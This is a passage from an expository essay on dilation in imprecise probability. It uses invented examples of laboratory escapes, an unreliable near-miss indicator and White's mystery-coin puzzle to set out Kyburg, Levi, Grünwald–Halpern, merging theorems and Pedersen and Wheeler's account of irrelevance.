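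Having more strains widens the range further. With four or more equally likely strains, an average probability of 0.3 is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for any one of them, so P(C) becomes 0–0.10 whichever strain the laboratory identifies. The same happens with two strains if nobody knows how common each is, since either might be the rare one.

These results assume that an escape is equally likely with either strain. If it is not, learning the strain also changes the probability of A, which can prevent dilation. Suppose the two strains are equally common, but the probability of an escape is 0.18 with strain 1 and 0.02 with strain 2. P(A) is still 0.1 and P(C) still 0.03. Since C requires an escape, P(C) can't exceed 0.02 after strain 2. The range for P(C) is then 0–0.02 after strain 2 and 0.04–0.06 after strain 1, and neither range contains the original 0.03. In general, learning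 the strain strictly dilates C only if the probability of an escape with each strain is greater than the original P(C).

### What removes or limits the effect

If the analyst knows that the strain has no bearing on the second stage, x and y are both 0.3 and P(C) stays at 0.03. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that people who object to dilation often overlook this.

However, an analyst who records only a lower and an upper probability for each event can easily lose the information that two events are independent. Chrisman (2013), in *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities*, considers two unrelated coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. The probability of two heads then lies between 1/16 and 9/16, and every other combination of results has similar bounds. But if the set contains every probability measure that respects these bounds, seeing heads on one coin widens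 the range for heads on the other from between 1/4 and 3/4 to between 1/8 and 7/8.

The bounds allow measures under which the coins are dependent. One such measure gives two heads a probability of 1/16, heads then tails 7/16, tails then heads 3/16 and two tails 5/16. Under this measure, heads on the first coin lowers the probability of heads on the second from 1/4 to 1/8. To preserve independence, the set must exclude all such measures. The same problem can arise with the two strains when their frequency is given as a range, but not when they are equally likely, as in the example, because P(E) is then exactly 0.5.

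Often an analyst can't rule out a difference between the strains but can limit its size. Suppose x and y differ by no more than 0.2. With equally common strains, each then lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and learning the strain gives P(C) a range of 0.02–0.04. This is still dilation, but the new range is only a third as wide as 0–0.06. For other frequencies, if the difference is at most D, x lies within (1 − q) × D of the average and y within q × D. (The limits of 0 and 1 still apply.)

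If the analyst knows that strain 1 is more dangerous, with x exceeding y by at least 0.1, then x is at least 0.35 and y is at most 0.25. The range for C becomes 0.035–0.06 after strain 1 and 0–0.025 after strain 2. Neither range contains 0.03, so there is no dilation, although the analyst still has a range instead of a single number.

Data on one strain also help with the other, because the average of x and y is fixed. If a study establishes that x is 0.4, y must be 0.2.

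### Kyburg and Levi on keeping the average

Suppose the laboratory announces that it holds strain 1. Must the analyst now report 0–0.06, or may she go on using 0.03?

Philosophers call this the choice of a reference class, the group of cases whose frequency one uses as the probability for a single case. An escape from this laboratory would belong to the class of all escapes, 30 per cent of which spread beyond control. It would also belong to the narrower class of strain-1 escapes, for which the figure could be anything from 0 to 60 per cent.

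The philosopher Henry Kyburg would have kept the 30 per cent. On his account, figures for the narrower class replace those for the broader class if the two conflict, but not if the narrower class's range merely contains the broader one's. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this makes strict dilation impossible in his theory, but requires giving up conditioning. Even in his theory, new information from conflicting classes can sometimes make an estimate less precise.

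Isaac Levi took the opposite view, that one should use the narrowest class one knows the case belongs to, however wide the resulting probability range. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, he compares the two approaches using urns. In one example, a fair coin decides which of two urns a ball is drawn from. The first urn holds 90 red balls and 10 blue. The second holds one white ball and either 90 red and 9 blue or 80 red and 19 blue. Before the toss, the probability of drawing red is 0.85–0.9. If the coin picks the second urn, the range widens to 0.8–0.9.

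Levi adopts the wider range, while Kyburg keeps 0.85–0.9. But Kyburg changes his probability for white from 0.005 to 0.01, because these two figures conflict. His answers now come from different classes and are not quite consistent. If red has a probability of 0.9 and white 0.01, blue must have 0.09, which is below his lower bound of 0.095.

Dilation does not occur in that case, because the other result of the toss would have given red a probability of exactly 0.9. In another of Levi's cases, where dilation does occur, a blindfolded person draws a ball from one of two urns, and nobody knows how likely each urn was to be chosen. One urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and the other holds 10 black and 90 white. The ball wins if it has the majority colour of its urn, so the probability of a win is 0.9.

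The ball turns out to be black, so it wins only if it came from the mostly black urn. The probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how likely that urn was to begin with. A white ball would have had the same effect. Kyburg still gives a win 0.9. But Levi calls this getting "something for nothing", because Kyburg has gone from complete ignorance about the urn to 90 per cent confidence after seeing one ball.

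Kyburg's answers are what a person would reach by conditioning if she had thought the two urns equally likely. Similarly, if the analyst keeps 0.03 whichever strain the laboratory names, her answer matches only one measure in her set, the one under which the strain makes no difference. She has no evidence that favours this measure over the others.

Levi also has a more general argument, based on bets that are called off if some condition fails. Before the announcement, the analyst can consider a bet on C that is void unless the laboratory holds strain 1. The probabilities relevant to this bet run from 0 to 0.06. When she learns that the laboratory holds strain 1, she rules out only the case in which the bet would have been void. If her standards for judging evidence have not changed, she should evaluate the bet as she did before.

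Levi acknowledges a drawback of his position. Because he allows people to revise their standards for judging evidence, and so to reach a narrower range, he must explain when they may do so. Kyburg doesn't have to explain this, because his standards are fixed. An older rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable figures. Here that would be the class of all escapes, which Kyburg also favours, but Williamson (2022) argues in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* that Reichenbach's rule has formidable problems of its own.

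Levi's range of 0–0.06 seems to describe correctly what the analyst knows about this laboratory, because the average was not evidence about strain 1 in particular.

### Acting on the average

The analyst may not need to act differently after hearing the name of the strain. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who must treat a patient for either flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor doesn't know which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern defend this.

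The argument uses maxmin expected utility, the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value over the set of probability measures. Suppose that an escape has occurred and officials must predict whether it will spread beyond control, with a loss of 1 if they are wrong. If they plan to predict "no" whichever strain escaped, their expected loss is 0.3 under every measure. A plan that varies with the strain can't have a better worst case, because under one measure in the set the chance of uncontrolled spread is the same for both strains, and no plan then has an expected loss below 0.3.

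Suppose instead that the officials decide only after they learn the strain, using the range 0–0.6. The expected loss could be as high as 0.6 if they predict "no" and as high as 1 if they predict "yes". Tossing a fair coin between the two gives an expected loss of 0.5 at every probability in the range, which is the lowest worst case available. Deciding stepwise therefore leaves them with an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 0.3, whatever the truth about the strains.

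Ignoring the strain also has the advantage that the officials estimate their expected loss correctly. Over many escapes, split equally between the two strains, "no" would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. That rate is an average across both strains, and for strain 1 alone it could be as high as 60 per cent.

The officials have less reason to ignore the strain when they know something about how it affects the spread. If they knew that x was 0.6 and y was 0, they could predict "yes" for strain 1 and "no" for strain 2, and their expected loss would fall to 0.2.

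It can also fail when the stakes depend on the finding. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, someone sees one number, either 0 or 1, and must predict a second, also 0 or 1. The penalty for a wrong prediction is 1 if the two numbers match and 2 if they differ. If the second number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, always making the same prediction has an expected penalty of up to 1. Predicting the number seen with probability 1/3, and the other number with probability 2/3, has an expected penalty of 2/3 under every measure. This is the best choice both before and after the observation, so planning in advance and deciding stepwise lead to the same choice.

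*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) treats the choice between ignoring the finding and conditioning on it as a game against an opponent who picks the probability measure. Which option is better depends on what the opponent knows when he picks.

Teddy Seidenfeld had already pointed out that someone who applies the maxmin rule stepwise would pay not to receive the information. In the prediction example, the officials would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid learning the strain. Seidenfeld counts this against the maxmin rule itself, whereas Grünwald and Halpern object only to applying it stepwise.

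## A warning indicator of unknown reliability

An analyst may have a warning sign for an escape but not know how reliable it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(A) is exactly 0.2 and P(B given A) is exactly 0.5, so P(C) is 0.1. The warning sign is a monthly count of near-miss reports at the laboratory, with a high count read as positive and a low count as negative.

The indicator's reliability, r, is the probability that it reads correctly, meaning positive if an escape is coming and negative if not. The analyst assumes that r is the same in both cases. She thinks it could be as high as 0.9, because careless laboratories have more near misses, or as low as 0.3, because watchful staff report more of them. Her set contains one measure for each value of r from 0.3 to 0.9. Under every measure, the count is relevant to B only through A, so P(B given A) stays at 0.5 after any reading.

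### One reading

The table applies Bayes' rule at the two ends of the range for r.

| | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and positive) | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| P(not A and positive) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| P(A given positive) | 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692 |
| **P(C given positive)** | **0.048** | **0.346** |
| P(A and negative) | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
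| P(not A and negative) | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| P(A given negative) | 0.14 / 0.38 = 0.368 | 0.02 / 0.74 = 0.027 |
| **P(C given negative)** | **0.184** | **0.014** |

Intermediate values of r give intermediate probabilities. A positive reading therefore widens P(C) from 0.1 to the range 0.048–0.346, and a negative reading widens it to 0.014–0.184. Both ranges extend above and below 0.1, so this is strict dilation.

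At r = 0.5 the reading is no better than a coin toss, and P(C) stays at 0.1. A positive reading makes an escape more likely if r is above 0.5 and less likely if r is below 0.5. Strict dilation occurs whenever the range for r includes values on both sides of 0.5, and the new ranges are wider the further those values are from 0.5. If r lay between 0.4 and 0.6, either reading would give P(C) a range of only 0.071–0.136. *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities* (Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1994) reports a similar relation for a wide variety of models, in which the extent of dilation depends on how far certain key measures are from one that makes the evidence and the event independent.

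### Calibration on past cases

The analyst can calibrate the indicator on past cases in which she knows both the reading and whether an escape followed. Suppose she finds twenty such cases, and the reading was correct in eighteen.

If each measure assigns probability 1 to a single value of r, conditioning on this record does not narrow the range for r. Under a measure with r = 0.3, the probability of eighteen correct readings in twenty is about 4 in 100 million. Because that probability is not zero, the measure stays in the set, and its r is still 0.3. *Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (2023) notes that full Bayesian updating, if applied directly in such a model, keeps every process that could have generated the data.

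The analyst could add a rule for dropping measures that fit the record badly. Or she could use measures that are themselves uncertain about r. Suppose that the measure at the low end treats r as if three of ten earlier readings had been correct, and the measure at the high end as if nine of ten had been. (Formally, these are beta distributions with parameters 3 and 7, and 9 and 1.) The expected values of r are 0.3 and 0.9. Since only the expected value matters for a single reading, the ranges in the table are unchanged. After the twenty past cases, the expected values become

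(3 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 0.7 and (9 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 0.9.

| Reading | P(C) with r from 0.3 to 0.9 | P(C) with r from 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.048–0.346 | 0.184–0.346 |
| Negative | 0.014–0.184 | 0.014–0.048 |

P(C) was exactly 0.1 before the reading, so the calibrated indicator still replaces a single number with a range. But under every measure, a positive reading now raises P(C) and a negative reading lowers it, so neither range contains 0.1 and dilation no longer occurs.

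A much smaller improvement would have removed the dilation. With r between 0.55 and 0.9, the range for P(C) is 0.117–0.346 after a positive reading and 0.014–0.085 after a negative one. More past cases also narrow the ranges. If the indicator had been correct in 800 of 1,000 past cases, a positive reading would put P(C) between 0.246 and 0.251.

The past cases also need to include some escapes, unless the analyst is right that r is the same with and without one. Cases with no escape show only how often the count gives a false alarm. Suppose they establish that it does so 10 per cent of the time, but the probability of a positive reading before an escape could still be anything from 0 to 1. P(C) would then range from 0 to 0.357 after a positive reading and from 0 to 0.109 after a negative one, so it would dilate again. This limits calibration for rare events, because most of the available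 cases will be ones in which the event did not occur.

### Ten readings of the same laboratory

If the analyst has no past cases, she might try taking more readings of the laboratory she is worried about. Suppose that she collects ten monthly counts, and that these are independent of one another given A and r. It is easiest to work with the odds on A, which start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Each positive reading multiplies them by r / (1 − r), and each negative reading divides them by the same amount. After k positive and m negative readings, the odds are

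0.25 × (r / (1 − r))^(k − m).

Ten positive readings multiply the odds by (3/7)^10, or about 0.0002, if r = 0.3, and by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, if r = 0.9. The table gives the resulting probabilities of A, again for measures that each assign probability 1 to a single value of r.

| Readings | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positive | 0.00005 | 0.999 | nearly 1 |
| 8 positive, 2 negative | 0.0015 | 0.976 | nearly 1 |
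| 5 positive, 5 negative | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 negative | 0.999 | 0.00005 | nearly 0 |

With the uncalibrated indicator, ten positive readings leave P(A) anywhere from 0.00005 to nearly 1, and ten negative readings leave it anywhere from nearly 0 to 0.999. After ten positive readings, P(C) ranges from about 0.00003 to 0.5, a much wider range than after one. Only an even split of positive and negative readings avoids this widening, and the analyst then learns nothing about A.

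If calibration shows that r is between 0.7 and 0.9, the same ten positive readings put P(A) above 0.999 under every measure, and P(C) is almost exactly 0.5.

### Why the readings cannot replace the past cases

About 70 per cent of readings will be positive if an escape is coming and r is 0.7, but also if no escape is coming and r is 0.3. More generally, A with reliability r predicts the same readings as "not A" with reliability 1 − r, so no number of readings can favour one over the other. In the past cases, the analyst knows whether an escape followed, so she can count the correct readings and estimate r.

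Measures that assign probability 1 to a single value of r also give odd results for long series of readings. Suppose that 85 per cent of several thousand readings are positive. With r = 0.3, the expected proportion is 30 per cent if an escape is coming and 70 per cent if not, and neither fits. The measure still puts the probability of an escape close to zero, because 70 is closer to 85. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, object to this feature of standard learning models. In such models, people who see a frequency that should be impossible attribute it to chance, however large the sample, and never question the model.

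They study people who are uncertain about how the signals work and rule out no frequency in advance. The two beta distributions have this property. After ten positive readings and no calibration, they give P(A) a range of 0.002 to 0.9999, only slightly less extreme than before. As the number of readings grows without limit, the odds on A settle at

0.25 × (density of r at f) / (density of r at 1 − f),

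where f is the long-run proportion of positive readings. If f is 0.8, the ratio of densities is 1/256 for the first distribution and 65,536 for the second. P(A) is then 0.001 under one and 0.9999 under the other, and further readings will not change this. If the analyst first checks the twenty past cases, both ratios are above 16 million, and both measures make an escape almost certain.

An indicator can even become weaker evidence as positive readings accumulate. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for radioactive residue in a country suspected of a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites might look conclusive. But if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect that their instruments were responding to something else, such as the local geology.

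Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a small amount of uncertainty about r can leave two people with substantially different opinions in the long run. They construct such cases arbitrarily close to any standard model, in which each person is certain of the frequencies.

Whether two analysts end up agreeing can depend on how quickly the density of r falls away from its peak. Suppose that one analyst is nearly certain that r is 0.80, another is nearly certain that it is 0.75, and 80 per cent of readings turn out positive. The first concludes that an escape is coming. The second has to weigh two explanations: r is 0.80 and an escape is coming, or r is 0.20 and no escape is coming. The first value is 0.05 from the one she expected, and the second is 0.55 away. If her density falls with the square of the distance, it is about 11², or 121, times as high at 0.80 as at 0.20, however narrow the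 peak is, and her P(A) levels off at about 0.97. If her density is normal, that ratio grows without limit as the peak narrows, and the two analysts end up agreeing. In the canonical example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, agreement is also fragile when the tails fall slowly, but not when they are normal or exponential.

### Other ways of updating on repeated readings

Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when they represent it with a set of probabilities. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider find that signals of ambiguous quality can keep ambiguity from vanishing even as the number of signals grows without bound.

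*Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information* (Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang, 2025) studies someone who estimates a quantity from many sources without knowing how precise each one is. With measure-by-measure conditioning, each measure eventually concentrates on a single value, but these values fill an interval. Suppose half the sources report 9 and half report 11, and any source could deserve up to four times the weight of any other. The weighted average could then be as low as (4 × 9 + 11) / 5 = 9.4 or as high as 10.6, however many sources there are.

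*Improving Robust Decisions with Data* revisits the model of Reshidi and colleagues with a different method. It uses the plain average of the signals, and the ambiguity disappears in the limit as the number of signals grows. This works because all the signals have the same mean, whatever their precision. It may fail if the means are ambiguous too, which is closer to the position of an analyst who does not know which way her indicator points.

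Another option is maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the probability measures that made the observed data most likely. In *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information*, Iijima compares updating rules by the decision maker's worst-case expected payoff, evaluated before any signals arrive. When the decision maker will see many signals from an unchanging source, maximum-likelihood updating does best by this standard, and full Bayesian updating is generally inefficient, sometimes highly so.

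The rule has mixed results for the indicator. If each measure is again certain of one value of r, from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of ten positive readings is about 0.070 with r = 0.9 and 0.023 with r = 0.3. The rule keeps only r = 0.9 and makes an escape nearly certain, although the readings are only about three times as probable with that value as with r = 0.3. A hundred positive readings would justify the choice, because an indicator with a reliability of 0.3 can't plausibly produce them, with or without an escape.

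But if 60 per cent of a long series is positive, A with r = 0.6 and "not A" with r = 0.4 fit the readings equally well. The rule keeps r = 0.4 only because "not A" started out four times as probable as A, and the analyst becomes nearly certain that no escape is coming. The resulting range is narrow, but all the evidence for it predates the first reading.

### Data on the first stage and the link to the second

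Up to this point the near-miss count had no separate bearing on B. Suppose now that it might, because staff who report every near miss may also be quicker to contain an escape. Let u be the probability of B given an escape that follows a positive reading, and v the same probability after a negative reading. If r is exactly 0.9, nine in ten escapes follow a positive reading, so

0.9 × u + 0.1 × v = 0.5.

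By the bounds in the previous section, u lies between 0.44 and 0.56, and v can be anything from 0 to 1. P(C) is then between 0.31 and 0.38 after a positive reading and between 0 and 0.027 after a negative one.

No record of readings and escapes, however long, can narrow these ranges. Two measures that agree about readings and escapes but differ about u give every such record the same probability, so the record cannot favor one over the other. A measure might already make u depend on the indicator's reliability, in which case the record would change its value of u, but the record could not test that dependence. For the same reason, the analyst in the previous section could not learn which strain spreads more easily from a complete count of how often each strain escapes. She needs cases in which someone also recorded whether the pathogen spread.

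*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example in which better data make this kind of ignorance more visible. Officials are considering a policy for one population and have a study of another. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of it. The officials also believe the difference between the two effects is zero on average, so the expected effect in the target population is exactly 0. The study identifies the right effect with probability p.

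If the study indicates an effect of 2, the expected effect in the target population lies between 2p − 1 and 3(2p − 1). A useless study, with p = 0.5, leaves it at 0. A study with p = 0.9 gives a range of 0.8–2.4, and a perfect study gives 1–3. A better study gives a wider range because its result has more influence on the estimate, and so does the unknown difference between the populations. Zero is outside the range whenever p is above 0.5, so the expected effect does not dilate. As with the calibrated indicator, the officials know the direction of the effect but no longer have a precise estimate.

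### When opinions merge in the long run

Statisticians have proved several theorems about when people who start with different probabilities come to agree. In 1954 Leonard Savage argued that a Bayesian who gives the truth a nonzero probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* describes this as a compound result, in which each investigator becomes practically certain of the true hypothesis and the shared evidence brings them all into agreement.

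This requires the investigators to know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Two analysts who agree that r is 0.8 meet the condition. If one starts with P(A) = 0.01 and the other with 0.6, ten positive readings raise both probabilities above 0.9999. The condition fails when r is in dispute.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. It applies to two measures when any event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first, a condition called absolute continuity. The two then merge with probability 1 under the first measure, meaning that the largest gap between them on any event shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary.

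Measures that assign probability 1 to different values of r violate this condition. If r = 0.9, the long-run proportion of positive readings must be 0.9 or 0.1, and if r = 0.3, it must be 0.3 or 0.7. Each measure therefore assigns probability zero to the only proportions the other allows.

The two beta distributions satisfy the condition, but the theorem then guarantees agreement only about future readings. After a long series in which 80 per cent are positive, both measures give the next reading about an 80 per cent chance of being positive. They still disagree almost completely about A, which the readings never reveal. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise distinguish agreement about future frequencies from agreement about the underlying state. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that ambiguity fades if the evidence supports a set of models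 with identical predictions, which is easier to achieve than learning the truth. For example, a model with an escape and r = 0.8 predicts the same readings as one with no escape and r = 0.2.

Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to sets of probabilities in 1990. According to Stewart and Nielsen, their result covers sets that meet these conditions:

- The set is closed and convex.
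- Its measures all agree about which events have a probability of zero.
- It consists of the mixtures of finitely many measures.

Stewart and Nielsen proved the same for Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating on evidence that changes the probabilities of some events without making any certain.

### Dilation as data accumulate

Herron and colleagues studied a case in which dilation does not go away. A statistician estimates an unknown quantity from n measurements with normally distributed errors and reports the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, whose length is proportional to 1/√n. Before she sees the data, the probability that the interval will contain the true value is exactly 0.95, whatever her starting opinion about the quantity.

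Now suppose her starting opinion is a contamination set, in which a fixed share of the probability is arbitrary. The statisticians Luis Pericchi and Peter Walley showed in 1991 that the probability of 0.95 dilates when she sees the data, and continues to dilate as n grows. Seidenfeld and his co-authors add that the dilation disappears in the limit if the interval's length is instead proportional to √(log n / n), which shrinks slightly more slowly.

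The table illustrates this with a normal base distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), an arbitrary share of 10 per cent, measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, and data that average 0. The longer interval extends √(2 log n / n) on either side of the average.

| Measurements | Usual interval | Probability that it contains the true value | Longer interval | Probability that it contains the true value |
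|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.196 | 0.82–0.98 | ±0.30 | 0.987–0.999 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0196 | 0.36–0.996 | ±0.043 | 0.999 to nearly 1 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.00196 | 0.05–0.9996 | ±0.0053 | 0.9999 to nearly 1 |

The lower bounds come from placing the whole arbitrary share just outside the interval. At the edge of the usual interval, the data are always about 15 per cent as likely as at its centre. But the advantage of a value close to the data over the widely spread base distribution grows in proportion to √n, so the arbitrary share takes up more and more of the updated probability. At the edge of the longer interval, the relative likelihood falls in proportion to 1/n, which more than cancels this growth.

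The interval also shrinks as the data accumulate, so the statistician's question gets harder each time. If she asked only whether the quantity lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability range in this example would narrow toward 1, because values outside those limits would fit the data increasingly poorly.

The contamination set doesn't meet the conditions for merging. Its arbitrary part can put all its probability on any single value, so the measures in the set don't all assign zero probability to the same events, and no finite number of measures generates the set. The lower bound uses a different contamination for each sample, placed just outside that sample's interval, whereas any one misplaced contamination fixed in advance would eventually stop mattering.

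In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) attribute a more drastic instability to the same cause. They examine a framework in which one calculates the best possible bounds after seeing the data, and some of the permitted starting opinions may have given those data an extremely small probability. They describe the resulting brittleness as an extreme form of dilation.

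Herron and colleagues contrasted dilation with the merging of opinions. In their 1997 paper they also warned that behavior in the limit is not always a useful guide to the short run. Stewart and Nielsen accept the warning but reject the contrast, since a set of probabilities can dilate after one observation and still merge later.

With the two beta distributions and their mixtures, a single reading of the indicator dilates P(C). If the analyst then collects past cases with known outcomes, the measures' distributions for r converge, and the range for P(C) after that same reading shrinks towards a single number. The merging theorems don't establish how many cases this will take.

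## A coin of unknown bias and a prisoner's question: is dilation a fault?

Much of the philosophical argument about dilation concerns a puzzle with two coins. One is fair, and the other, which Pedersen and Wheeler call the mystery coin, has an unknown bias. Someone tosses both coins, and neither toss affects the other. A listener sees neither result, but a truthful witness tells her whether the coins match. How likely is it now that the fair coin landed heads?

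Let r be the probability that the mystery coin lands heads. The listener knows only that r is above 0 and below 1, and her set contains one measure for each possible value of r.

| | Mystery coin heads | Mystery coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin heads | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 |
| Fair coin tails | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 |

Under every measure, the probability of a match is r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is r/2 divided by 1/2, which is r. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − r. The listener began with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads, but after either message it could be anything between 0 and 1.

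The witness reports a match with probability r if the fair coin landed heads, and a mismatch with probability r if it landed tails. His report is an indicator of heads with reliability r, like the near-miss count in the previous section, so strict dilation again requires values of r on both sides of 1/2. If r lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9 after a reported match and between 0.1 and 0.4 after a reported mismatch, so heads does not dilate.

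The dilation is harder to accept here than in Walley's example, because the listener knows that the two tosses are independent. In Walley's example, nobody knew how they were connected.

### White's argument

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that a variant of this case refutes the use of sets of probabilities. Four claims about it look reasonable:

- Before the message, heads has a probability of 1/2 for the fair coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the mystery coin.
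- After hearing that the coins match, the listener must give heads the same probability for both coins, since either both landed heads or neither did.
- The message is no evidence about how the mystery coin landed.
- The message is no evidence about how the fair coin landed.

These claims can't all be true. If the message changes neither probability, the fair coin stays at 1/2 and the mystery coin at 0–1, although the two should now be equal. White rejects the first claim and holds that the listener should have given the mystery coin a probability of 1/2 from the start. He relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Neither message then changes either probability, so there is no dilation.

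White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It holds that if you know you will give an event a certain probability tomorrow, and that you will be reasoning well and will have forgotten nothing, you should give it that probability today. The listener knows that she will soon have a range of 0–1 for the fair coin, whichever message she hears. The principle seems to require her to adopt that range now, which would be absurd because she knows the coin is fair.

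### Whether the message is evidence about the fair coin

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, gives up the last of the four claims. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, he says that one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because they are connected in an unknown way. In the puzzle, a match raises the probability of heads to 0.9 if r is 0.9 and lowers it to 0.1 if r is 0.1. Heads and a match are independent only if r is exactly 1/2, and the listener has no reason to single out that value.

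If the listener later learns that the bias r is 0.9, she should conclude that the fair coin very probably landed heads, but only because she remembers that the coins matched. So the message was evidence about the fair coin from the start, although she couldn't tell whether it favored heads or tails until she learned the bias.

In 2015 Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argued that intuitions about messages of this kind, in which a witness reports that one event happened if and only if another did, are unreliable even when every probability is a single number rather than a range. Suppose the listener already knew that r was 0.9. A match then moves the fair coin's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, and a mismatch moves it to 0.1. The mystery coin's probability stays at 0.9 in both cases. Many people would wrongly expect the fair coin's probability to be the one that doesn't change.

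This weakens White's case but does not refute all of it. With a known r of 0.9, the two messages move the probability in opposite directions, so the listener can't predict which way it will move. In the original puzzle, her new range is the same after either message, so she can predict it exactly. This is why White needs the Reflection Principle.

### The appeal to the Reflection Principle

For a single probability function, the principle follows from the rule about averages, because identical future values average to that same value. Each measure in the listener's set satisfies this rule. For example, the measure with r = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch, which average to 1/2.

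The range is the same after either message, but the measures change places within it, as they did with the near-miss experts. The range doesn't record this swap, which matters when bets are combined. Suppose one bet pays 1 if the coins match and the fair coin landed heads, and another pays 1 if the coins differ and the fair coin landed heads. Their expected values are r/2 and (1 − r)/2, so each could be worth anything between 0 and 1/2, but together they are worth exactly 1/2, whatever r is. A listener who adopted the range of 0–1 before hearing either message would miss this.

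In 2012 Brett Topey argued that Joyce's account, combined with the Reflection Principle, leads to inconsistent beliefs in White's case. He concluded that defenders of sets must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept a precise probability in this case. The two bets seem to provide such a reason, at least for rejecting a version of the principle that applies to ranges.

Before the message, the listener would pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads, but she knows that after either message she may refuse the same bet at that price. This is odd, but whether it is irrational depends on how people should make decisions with probability ranges and whether they may ever turn down free evidence.

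One remedy that Bradley and Steele consider is to limit which sets count as reasonable, but the limits would have to be very strict to work here. Even if r lies between 0.45 and 0.55, either message widens the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.45–0.55. To rule dilation out, the listener would have to claim to know either that the mystery coin is fair or which way it is biased, although she knows neither.

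### Irrelevance and independence

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They agree with Joyce that the message and the fair coin are dependent, and with White that the message can be irrelevant to the listener's estimate. They rely on three notions that are equivalent for a single probability function but come apart for sets:

- E is epistemically irrelevant to A if the range for A is the same after E, after "not E" and before either.
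- A and E are epistemically independent if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.
- A and E are completely independent if they are independent under every measure in the set.

Complete independence implies epistemic independence, which implies that E is irrelevant to A. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose P(E) is exactly 0.5, and P(A given E) and P(A given not E) can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, in any combination. The range for A is then 0.4–0.6 both before and after learning whether E is true, so E is irrelevant to A. But learning whether A occurred widens the probability of E from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.4–0.6. If A occurred, the probability of E is lowest, at 0.4, when P(A given E) is 0.4 and P(A given not E) is 0.6.

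Pedersen and Wheeler also describe two events that are irrelevant to each other without being completely independent. A thick coin lands on its black side with probability 0.3, on its white side with 0.3, and on its edge with 0.4. An announcer reports the colour after each toss, but when the coin lands on its edge, he says "black" or "white" for reasons nobody knows. For each of two tosses, the probability that he says "black" ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever he says about the other. But whenever the second toss lands on its edge, he might repeat the colour he announced for the first, which would make the two announcements strongly dependent.

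Pedersen and Wheeler use these distinctions to criticize both sides of the debate about the mystery coin. They say that White is wrong to assume that irrelevance works in both directions and requires independence, and that Joyce is wrong to think the theory forces him to accept dilation. They propose that a listener who hears "match" may keep her probability of 1/2 that the fair coin landed heads, but that if she instead learns that it landed heads, her probability for a match may still widen to the range between 0 and 1.

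No single set can give both results under measure-by-measure conditioning. The fair coin's probability starts at exactly 1/2, so the message is irrelevant to it only if every measure still gives heads 1/2 afterwards. In that case heads and a match are independent under every measure, so learning that the fair coin landed heads also leaves the probability of a match at 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore construct one set for the message and another for the toss. They say their main aim is to show that sets can represent both intuitions, more than to defend this model as correct. It seems wrong as a model of the listener, because if the tosses are independent, keeping 1/2 after a match amounts to assuming that r is 1/2.

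Pedersen and Wheeler also give a betting argument for keeping 1/2, which they credit to the philosopher Clark Glymour. The listener and an opponent toss the two coins many times, with r fixed. Whenever the coins match, she guesses how the fair coin landed, and wins or loses one euro. If she chooses each guess by tossing another fair coin, she breaks even on average for every value of r. If she guesses in some other way and the opponent knows how, he can choose an r that will eventually bankrupt her. They conclude that the message is irrelevant in practice too.

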